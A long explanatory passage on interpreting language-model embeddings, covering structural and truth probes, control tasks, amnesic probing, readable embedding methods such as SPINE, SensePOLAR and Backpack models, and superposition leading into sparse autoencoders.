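$$D_{ij} = |B h_i - B h_j|^2$$

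The right-hand side is the squared distance between the two transformed vectors. Training adjusts $B$ to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$, for every pair of words within each sentence in a large set that people have parsed.

A small example shows why squared distances suit a tree. Let each link be a step of length 1 in a new perpendicular direction:

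- was = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- chef = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- went = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- to = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- store = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The squared distance is 1 from "was" to "chef" and 4 from "was" to "store", which matches the number of links between the words in each pair. The ordinary distances are 1 and 2, so the second does not match. If a real model's vectors had this arrangement among their other contents, $B$ could pick it out.

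To recover a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning joined all the words of a sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total length. They then counted how many of the true links this tree included, ignoring direction.

| Source of the tree | True links found |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| ELMo's input vectors after an untrained network | 59.8% |
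| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained network is the most informative comparison because it mixes context into the vectors and has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, but its weights are random. ELMo's 17-point advantage must therefore come from what it learned in training, which did not include any trees. A similar probe used the squared length of a transformed vector to predict a word's depth in the tree. It found the word at the top of the tree 90.1% of the time in BERT-large, compared with 64.4% for the untrained network. The probes also need few dimensions, since transforming BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions gave results as good as using all of them.

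More recent work finds clear weaknesses in structural probes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained them on BERT-large and two larger models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together in the sentence. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.4 when the subject and verb were only three words apart. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often linked the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". At a depth of ten links in the syntax tree, they did about as badly as the untransformed vectors.

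Overall, the probes still did far better than the baselines, and it made little difference whether the words were predictable. This suggests the probes were not simply linking words that often go together. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the errors. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour them. The tree could also be present in a form that no linear probe can capture, or the models may not represent it fully. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent.

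### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's success can also mislead, because the probe itself learns during training. For example, a probe could memorise that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). It would then score well on parts of speech even if the vectors only identified the words and held no grammatical information.

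Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to expose this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences, so "walk" might always count as a preposition. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, and called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

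$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the vectors from ELMo's first layer, the results for parts of speech were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

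The probes score almost equally well on the real labels. But the network with 1,000 units does almost as well on random labels, so its high score is weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, a network of that size got 92.3% of the real answers right and 93.0% of the random ones.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer is closer to the input, which makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to.

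In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model got 74.48% of a control task's random labels right, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether a score on random labels reflects only the probe. On ELMo, the same linear probe gets 71.2% of random labels right on the first layer and about 65% on the second, so the score also depends on how easily a word can be identified from its vector. Selectivity is thus most useful for comparing different probes on the same vectors.

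Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to new problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control.

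### Properties that go together

A probe with high selectivity may be detecting another property that is correlated with the one being tested. Random labels would not reveal this, because the other property does not predict them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the vectors encode the tested property.

Researchers train probes on the vectors of true and false statements to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that such probes can fail even on simple negation. This might happen if a probe has learned only that "Paris" and "France" go together, because it would then label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

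Probe results depend on what changes between training and testing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), truth probes on medical questions failed under negation and on questions from a different exam, but mostly kept working when the style of language changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for practical use on Google's Gemini models struggle with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

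A better test changes the property and leaves as much else as possible the same. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which examines whether models represent the direction of cause and effect, counts an answer as encoded only if a linear probe recovers it, the probe's answer reverses when a small change to the text reverses the correct answer, and control probes of the same form do no better than chance. A probe that responded only to the wording would probably fail the second condition.

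### Use, and what happens when a property is removed

A probe can show that information is available in a vector, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing the vector partway through the computation and checking whether the model's output changes.

One way to test a representation is to replace the property it encodes with a different one. Chalmers describes work from 2023 by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that plays the board game Othello. Probes could tell from the network's vectors which squares held black or white tiles. The researchers then altered a vector so that it indicated a white tile on one square instead of a black one, and the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone that the network represents the board and uses that representation.

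Another way is to remove the property altogether. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, found the directions it relied on, and removed them from the vectors. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the calculation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\, w$$

In the earlier example, context changed the vector for "bug" to (0.7, 0.3) after "soup" and to (0.3, 0.7) after "code". A probe could separate the two along the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction turns both vectors into (0.5, 0.5), so no probe can distinguish the insect from the software fault. If the model still made the same predictions, it could not have been using that difference.

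In a real model, other directions may hold the same information. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on what was left and removed its directions too, repeating this until a probe did no better than always giving the most common answer. They measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

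| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes easily detected phrase boundaries, but removing this information from BERT's representations did not make its predictions any less accurate. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

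Two details limit the conclusion about phrase boundaries. First, the input in these experiments included the word BERT had to predict, which made the task easy. When the word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start or end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2% respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did. Second, the experiments removed this information at the end of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at that point.

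A bigger problem was that, to remove all information about dependency relations, Elazar and colleagues had to take out 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, which would harm performance on almost any task. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property, so the original method could not show that the model used those two properties.

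They then tried more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction between that class's average vector and the average of all the others. That is only 41 directions for dependency relations and 12 for parts of speech. Removing dependency relations this way lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, and removing parts of speech lowered it to 86.9%. Removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. So BERT does use these properties, but the original figures greatly overstated how much.

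Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. But the old method's fault was that it removed too much information, and for phrase boundaries, even that did not harm BERT's performance. So the finding that BERT does not use them at that point, when the word is unmasked, is probably sound.

### Where in the model a property matters

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, made a similar comparison in two-layer transformers, small enough to examine closely. The models learned to complete strings of brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could recover the number of open brackets and the distances between brackets in the tree they form.

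Removing the directions that held this information had almost no effect on the models' answers. But preventing each closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random bracket lowered it by 1.4 points.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, and found that information about depth and distance helps direct attention to the right bracket. The models may therefore use this information before the point where removing it made no difference. The results of such experiments apply to a property at a particular place in the model and for a particular task.

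The same caution applies to the parts of a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They broke the model's vectors down into features, which are directions that each respond to one recognisable property. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and separately by how much the model's answer depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

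They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer changed between "true" and "false". Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Over five repeats with different samples, the averages were 10.5% for features high in both rankings, 5.9% for those high only for the probe, and 1.0% for random ones. Nearly all the changes were from "true" to "false", so removing the features did not make the model more honest. The experiment covered only one model and one task, but it shows that even a probe whose direction affects behaviour may give much of its weight to features that have little effect on the model's answers.

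### Meeting one condition and failing another

A label can be easy to read and still be wrong about what the vector contains. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to score language learners' writing proficiency from a model's vectors for their texts. Any teacher could read these scores, but the probes' performance fell by 37.9% on texts from other collections. The probes seem to have partly learned to recognise languages and topics that went with high or low scores in the training texts.

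A model's vectors can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the last layer found the correct value in 73.9% of these cases, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. Similarly, in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the models' vectors indicated the right direction of cause and effect much more often than their yes-or-no answers did. In such cases, someone who saw only the probe's output would know what information the model had but would wrongly predict its answer.

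The opposite case, in which a model uses information that people can't read, is very common. Each prediction depends on the numbers in the model's contextualised embeddings, and few of those numbers mean anything to a person on their own. This may be partly because of how the information is laid out. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* re-expressed word2vec vectors along new axes, chosen to be as statistically independent as possible. Judges found the intruder more often with these axes than with the original dimensions, although a simple linear calculation turns the old vectors into the new ones.

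## Giving the dimensions of an embedding readable names

Changing the axes made word2vec vectors somewhat easier to read, but a person still had to look at the top words on each axis and guess what they had in common. Several methods rebuild the embedding so that each dimension has a name, such as "nitrogen", "cold or hot" or "Is it about health?" The earliest of these methods worked on static embeddings.

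### Using only a few numbers for each word

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) argue in *SPINE* that a readable embedding should be sparse, with zeros on most dimensions, and should have no negative values. Their reason is that people describe a thing by naming a few features it has. Someone describing Pittsburgh, for example, might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but would not add that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. A word2vec vector, by contrast, has a nonzero value on every dimension.

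One way to get such an embedding is sparse coding, which *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* applied to word vectors in 2015. It rebuilds each vector $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary $D$, by choosing the new embedding $a$ and the dictionary to minimise

$$|x - aD|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |a_k|$$

over the whole vocabulary, with a further penalty that keeps the dictionary's entries small. The first term measures how badly the sum matches the original vector. The second produces the zeros. It charges $\lambda$ for every unit of $a_k$, however small $a_k$ already is, so an entry that improves the match by less than that drops all the way to zero.

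SPINE instead uses a small neural network that turns the 300 numbers of a GloVe or word2vec vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 and is trained to rebuild the original vector from them. Training also penalises any dimension whose average over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A dimension could meet this limit without any zeros, by having a value of 0.15 for every word, so training adds a penalty of $z(1-z)$ on each value $z$. This penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

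Subramanian and colleagues tested the result with word intrusion, the task of finding the odd word out of five. They sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions and gave each question to three people. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Starting vectors | Original | Sparse coding | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

Guessing would give 20%, so the original dimensions meant almost nothing to the judges. SPINE also partly separated the uses that a static vector blends. Among the top dimensions for "remote", the leading words were "villages" and "huts" in one, "mountainous" and "hilly" in another, and "button" and "click" in a third.

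A person still has to think of a name for each SPINE dimension. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this by building the dictionary out of the vectors of real words. The dictionary has 3,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as the past tense. Every other word then becomes an equation. Without the grammatical terms and the smallest numbers, the one for "carbon" is:

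- carbon = 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global + 0.10 atoms + 0.09 aluminum + 0.07 greenhouse

Some equations reflect news coverage more than a word's dictionary meaning. The largest term for "Coulson" is 0.85 hacking, presumably because of Andy Coulson, the British newspaper editor jailed over phone hacking. The equation for "roundabout" is mostly "bypass" and "roadway", with a smaller "clumsy" term from the word's other meaning.

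Judges found the intruder 80% of the time in these dimensions, and 84% when they also saw the dimension's name. The older sparse coding method scored 77% in the same test, far above its 28% and 42% in the SPINE study. Templeton used different starting vectors, three times as many dimensions and a stricter choice of test words, any of which could explain the difference. Intrusion scores are therefore hard to compare across studies, but in both studies sparse dimensions were much easier to read than the originals.

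### Scales between opposite senses

Another approach is to choose the names first. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues measured what words meant to people by having them rate each word on scales between two opposites, such as cold and hot. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) computed similar ratings from static embeddings in *The POLAR Framework*. Subtracting the vector for "hot" from the vector for "cold" gives a direction, and a word's position along it serves as its rating. In their illustration, "Alaska" has a stronger score on the cold-hot scale than on the hard-soft scale.

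POLAR has only one scale for "right" and "wrong" and one vector for "right", so it cannot separate the right answer from the right-hand side. Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *SensePOLAR*, extended it to contextualised embeddings by using opposite senses instead of opposite words. They demonstrated it on BERT, in five steps:

1. Take pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, a dictionary database, keeping the 1,763 pairs that have example sentences for both senses.
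2. Run BERT on the examples, such as "A strange sound came from the right side", and average the word's vectors to get one vector per sense.
3. Subtract the vector of each sense from that of its opposite. The result, $a_i$, is the direction of scale $i$.
4. Run BERT on the new sentence and take the vector $x$ of the word to be interpreted.
5. Find the scores $p_i$ that rebuild $x$ as a sum of the directions.

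If $A$ is the table with the directions as its rows, the last step is a change of basis:

$$A^{T} p = x, \qquad p = (A^{T})^{+} x$$

The sign of a score shows which pole the word leans towards, and its size shows how strongly. The plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse. When many sets of scores would rebuild $x$ equally well, the pseudo-inverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares.

The two-number vectors for "bug" from the earlier example show how this works. They were (0.7, 0.3) after "soup" and (0.3, 0.7) after "code". Suppose that the sense vectors give these two scales:

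- animate minus inanimate = (0.8, 0.2) − (0.3, 0.7) = (0.5, −0.5)
- harmful minus harmless = (0.7, 0.7) − (0.2, 0.2) = (0.5, 0.5)

The bug in the soup then scores 0.4 for animate and 1.0 for harmful, since 0.4 × (0.5, −0.5) + 1.0 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.7, 0.3). The bug in the code also scores 1.0 for harmful, but it scores −0.4 for animate, which marks it as inanimate.

If a third scale, from living to dead, has the same direction as the first, any two scores that add up to 0.4 will do for this pair, and the pseudo-inverse gives 0.2 to each. The score for animate halves although the vector is the same. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so at least 995 of the 1,763 scales are redundant, and each score depends partly on which other scales are on the list. Mathew and colleagues also warn that the scores become meaningless when there are about as many scales as dimensions, because the calculation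 becomes unstable.

Before interpreting a word's scores, Engler and colleagues subtracted those of an average word, which removes some of the crowding in BERT's vectors. To test the scales, they showed annotators common words in short contexts. For each word, annotators saw the five scales with the strongest scores mixed with five random ones from the weaker half, and chose the five that described the word best. Their choices included the top scale 87.6% of the time, against 50% by chance, and all five top scales 9.3% of the time, against 0.4% by chance. The test is fairly easy, because a scale only has to look more relevant than random ones.

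In a second test, annotators saw a word's scores on its ten strongest scales and had to say which of two senses was meant. They chose correctly about 95% of the time, but Engler and colleagues had picked the examples by hand.

### Embeddings made of yes-or-no answers

A question is easier to understand than a scale from "endemic" to "cosmopolitan". Question-based embeddings represent a whole text, not a single word, by the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about it. If the questions are "Is it about health?", "Is it about politics?" and "Does it report on research?", a sentence about a study of exercise and health becomes (1, 0, 1).

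A good embedding needs thousands of questions, too many for anyone to read. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange them in four levels, from broad to specific. They sort 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. For each cluster, they give a language model sample texts from inside and outside it, and the model writes ten questions with the answer "yes" for the texts inside and "no" for those outside. After removing near-duplicates, they link each question to the broader question it most nearly implies.

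They measure reading effort by what they call cognitive load, the number of questions a person must look at to see why two texts count as similar, which are those answered "yes" for both. The links between detailed and broad questions reduce this number, because a system can compare texts on the fourth level but display the third-level questions, and several detailed questions often share one broad one.

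The scores below are averages over several datasets for judging how similar two sentences are, clustering texts by topic, and finding the passage that answers a query:

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Best ordinary embedding | – | 85.9 | 43.1 | 58.0 |

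For similarity, the third level uses a quarter as many questions as the fourth and does almost as well. For retrieval, all four levels do worse than BM25, a standard keyword search method, which scores 43.2.

Replacing a question with a broader one can also change its meaning. In an example about low blood pressure, a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" In an automatic test, the detailed question implied the broad one in more than 67% of cases for many pairs of levels, so many substitutions remain doubtful. Oda and colleagues also measure reading effort only by counting questions, and they acknowledge that people still need to evaluate the questions more fully.

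### Models built from readable parts

All the methods so far start from a finished embedding and translate it. A model can instead have readable parts from the beginning. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave each word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, which they call sense vectors. A token's contextualised embedding is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words in view:

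$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, c_\ell(x_j)$$

Here $c_\ell(x_j)$ is the $\ell$-th sense vector of the word at position $j$. An ordinary transformer computes the non-negative weights $\alpha$ from the whole text, so context determines how much each sense vector contributes but doesn't change the vectors themselves.

The model scores each candidate $w$ for the next word by the dot product of $o_i$ with an output vector $e_w$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score splits into separate contributions:

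$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_j \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, (e_w \cdot c_\ell(x_j))$$

The meaning of a sense vector is the list of words whose scores it raises. For "science", sense 3 raises "fiction", "literacy" and "denial", sense 8 raises "experiments" and "rats", and sense 10 raises "settled". These senses are different ways in which "science" helps to predict what comes next, not senses as a dictionary would define them.

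This makes it possible to edit the model's behaviour in every sentence at once. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles raised the probability of the stereotypical pronoun. After prompts such as "My CEO said that", the model gave the more likely of "he" and "she" 4.34 times the probability of the other on average. Setting sense 10 of the job title to zero reduced this ratio to 2.88, and scaling it by a different amount for each job reduced the ratio to 2.16. Removing a gender direction from the input vectors of a comparable transformer only reduced the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

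Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, applied this design to a model that, like BERT, attends to words on both sides. iBERT has eight sense vectors per token and averages the token embeddings to represent a sentence. After extra training on texts that differed in style but not in content, it beat a matching BERT on STEL, a benchmark that measures how well embeddings capture writing style. With both of the study's training sets and a limit of 128 tokens, iBERT scored 38.6 and BERT 30.6. This advantage depended heavily on the training texts. When the extra training used only texts grouped by author, the two models scored about the same on STEL, and iBERT scored at most 8.0 on a related test of telling opposite styles apart, against 27.5 for BERT.

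Anand and colleagues named each of iBERT's senses after the styles that activated it most, rather than assigning styles in advance. They removed one sense at a time and measured how far sentences with a style moved towards sentences without it. Removing sense 3, which they associate with misspellings and missing capitals, closed 66% of the distance for those styles and barely affected others. Removing sense 7, which they associate with determiners and certainty, closed only 7%, so the sense with that name contains little of what sets those styles apart in the embedding.

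### Whether the name fits the number

Weak names like this one are a risk in all these methods, because they supply a name for every number even when no good one exists. SensePOLAR can always produce a word's top five scales. If a vector encodes something that is missing from the list, the calculation still reconstructs it by spreading it over the closest scales. On the scale from innocent to guilty, "doctor" leans heavily towards guilty, and Engler and colleagues suspect this is because stories about guilty doctors are more common than stories about innocent ones. In a classifier of film reviews, one of the scales that best separated bad reviews from good ones ran from endemic to cosmopolitan. The bad reviews were on the endemic side, but this is unlikely to be what the reviewers disliked about the films.

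Real words can be misleading labels too. Templeton trained a simple classifier on word equations to recognise favourable film reviews. Most of the largest weights made sense: "dreadful" and "horrible" counted against a film and "fabulous" counted for it. But "shall" also counted clearly in a film's favour. The top words on the dimension labelled "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". The dimension reflected a formal, old-fashioned tone, which angry online reviews tend not to have. Someone who trusted the label would have misunderstood the classifier, but could have corrected the mistake by looking up the top words.

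The problem is harder to see with question-based embeddings because the questions are so clear. In the hierarchical method, a small network for each question predicts the answer from an ordinary embedding of the text, without going through the text itself. The networks are trained on answers from a language model. Each one is in effect a probe, and can rely on some other property that usually accompanies a "yes".

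Even a correct name may not explain the original model. SensePOLAR derives its scores from BERT's vector, but BERT never computes them itself. A score could correctly place a word on the animate side of a scale that BERT's next layer doesn't use. Agreement with annotators can't rule this out, because they judge the word and not BERT's computation.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the copy need not explain the original if it replaces it. A classifier given only SensePOLAR scores must base its decisions on them, and if the classifier is linear, one can list how much each named score contributed to a decision. This answers the objection about use well, but it leaves open whether the names still describe the scores accurately.

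The best evidence on giving dimensions readable names comes from *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023). It starts from a lexicon that psychologists use to sort words into categories such as anger and family, and keeps 52 of them. For each category, it averages a language model's vectors for all the words. A new sentence's score for a category is its cosine similarity to that average. To check the scores, six people rated each of 100 sentences from a television comedy for every category, giving 31,200 ratings.

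Before any further training of the language model, SenteCon's scores agreed with these ratings much better than counts of the lexicon's words did. Lin and Morency then trained the model further to recognise emotions in the same programme. Classifiers using the 52 scores were still simple sums of named numbers, and they now did about as well as classifiers using the model's full vectors. But the scores now agreed with people's ratings less well than the word counts did.

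Lin and Morency say the reason is not obvious. The extra training may have rearranged the vectors around the few distinctions the task needed, so that all 52 scores came to measure mixtures of those distinctions. The classifier did use a score named "anger", but that score now matched what people mean by anger less closely. People can therefore see how a system built on a readable embedding calculates its output and still be misled about the reasons for it.

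This is less of a problem for Backpack models, because a sense vector is named for its effect on the output. But a few top words only briefly summarise a vector that changes the score of every word in the vocabulary. The weights on the sense vectors are harder to interpret. An ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters computes them, and why it gives sense 10 of "nurse" a large weight in one sentence and a small one in another is as hard to explain as anything else a transformer does. Hewitt and colleagues believe that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including Backpacks.

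### What readability costs

The price in accuracy depends mostly on the task. Higher scores are better throughout this table.

| Readable embedding | Task | Ordinary version | Readable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINE, from word2vec | Sorting questions by type | 88.4 | 92.4 |
| SPINE, from word2vec | Word similarity | 68.4 | 62.8 |
| Templeton's word equations | Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4 | 86.5 |
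| Templeton's word equations | Analogies | 88 | 20 |
| SensePOLAR | Finding answers in a passage | 93.15 | 93.12 |
| SensePOLAR | Sentence similarity | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| SenteCon, no extra training | Sentiment of film reviews | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Backpack | Predicting a passage's last word | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Backpack | Preferring grammatical sentences | 81.9 | 76.3 |

Embeddings with readable dimensions do almost as well as the originals at sorting texts into a few classes, and sometimes better. They do much worse on tasks that depend on exact positions, such as analogies and, for the question-based embeddings, retrieval. A few named numbers can preserve the difference between a good review and a bad one, but they discard much of the detail that determines which words or passages are close together.

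SensePOLAR's small losses in accuracy show that it preserves the information in the embeddings, but not that its scales describe that information well. If its 1,763 directions cover all 768 dimensions, the change of basis discards nothing, and a new linear layer could in principle reproduce any linear calculation on the original vectors, even if the scales had meaningless names. Engler and colleagues found the larger losses mainly on tasks with little training data, which fits this explanation, because the new layer has fewer examples to learn from.

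For sparse embeddings, the trade-off between readability and usefulness is more direct. Subramanian and colleagues found that embeddings with 2,000 or more dimensions were easier to read than those with 1,000 but did far worse on tasks. In the extreme case, every word would have its own dimension, and the embedding would be perfectly readable but contain no information about which words are alike.

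Models with readable parts also need more parameters. The largest Backpack has 170 million, compared with 124 million for the transformer it roughly matches at predicting text, and it takes longer to train. iBERT has 171 million, compared with 150 million, and runs about 2% slower. These increases are modest, but both models are tiny by current standards, and Hewitt and colleagues leave open whether the Backpack design would keep up with transformers at larger sizes.

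## Breaking embeddings into learned features

A list of scales or questions limits an interpretation to properties someone thought of beforehand. Another approach learns the properties from the model's vectors and names them afterwards, as SPINE did for static embeddings. Its use on contextualised embeddings draws heavily on a theory of how a vector could hold more properties than it has entries.

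### More features than dimensions

A feature is a direction in the vector space with one recognisable meaning. A vector from the smaller BERT has 768 entries, so at most 768 features can be at right angles to each other. A language model surely needs to distinguish more properties than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examined how a network could store extra features by letting their directions overlap, which they call superposition.

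The word "bug" provides a small example, because it can also mean a hidden microphone. Suppose that a model has to fit three features into two numbers and spaces their directions 120 degrees apart:

- insects = (1, 0)
- software = (−0.5, 0.87)
- spying = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of the vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. The word "bug" in a sentence about soup activates only the "insects" feature, so its vector is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for insects, −0.5 for software and −0.5 for spying. The last two should be 0. They are negative because the directions are not at right angles to each other, and this error is called interference. A ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, removes the interference here and leaves the correct readings.

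The trouble starts when several features are on together, as in a sentence about a moth stuck in a computer.

| Features on | Vector | Readings (insects, software, spying) | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Insects and software | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features on, the threshold still removes the false reading, but both true readings are half what they should be. With all three on, the vectors cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that no method of reading could then tell "all on" from "all off".

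Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. Shi and colleagues work this out for two features that share a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. Each feature is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. Reading the number with a threshold gives the wrong result only when both are on, which has probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error over the two features is $2p^2$. Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an expected squared error of $p$. If each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

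Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn this trade-off during training. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature gives a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour, which a threshold at zero does not remove. A higher threshold removes it but also lowers the true reading.

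The number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a vector with hundreds of entries can hold a great many features with little interference between any two.

Superposition is another reason to distrust a linear probe that finds nothing. In the example of two features sharing one number, no linear probe can account for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. But when they are rare, a probe with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly.

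These results come from toy networks whose features the experimenters chose. For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that many units in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example is a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

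But this mixing can occur even when features do not overlap. Suppose that insects have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and software the direction (0.71, −0.71). Both entries of the vector respond to both features, although the two features are at right angles and turning the axes by 45 degrees would separate them completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between features rather than by what single units respond to. They add that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from each cause. Some of it probably comes from the choice of axes, since changing the axes of word2vec vectors made them easier to read without adding dimensions.

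Elhage and colleagues explain why we should not expect the entries of an embedding to mean anything. If we applied an invertible linear transformation to all of a model's embeddings and built its inverse into the weights that follow, the model would produce exactly the same outputs from entirely different entries.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an embedding is a sum of a few features from a long list, dictionary learning might recover the list. Sparse coding, described in the previous section, is one form of dictionary learning, and researchers used it in 2018 to recover the senses of a word blended in its static vector. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to contextualised embeddings, representing a word's vector in a particular sentence as a weighted sum of dictionary entries.

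The most common tool is now the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a finished model's vectors. It has two halves. The encoder turns an embedding $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

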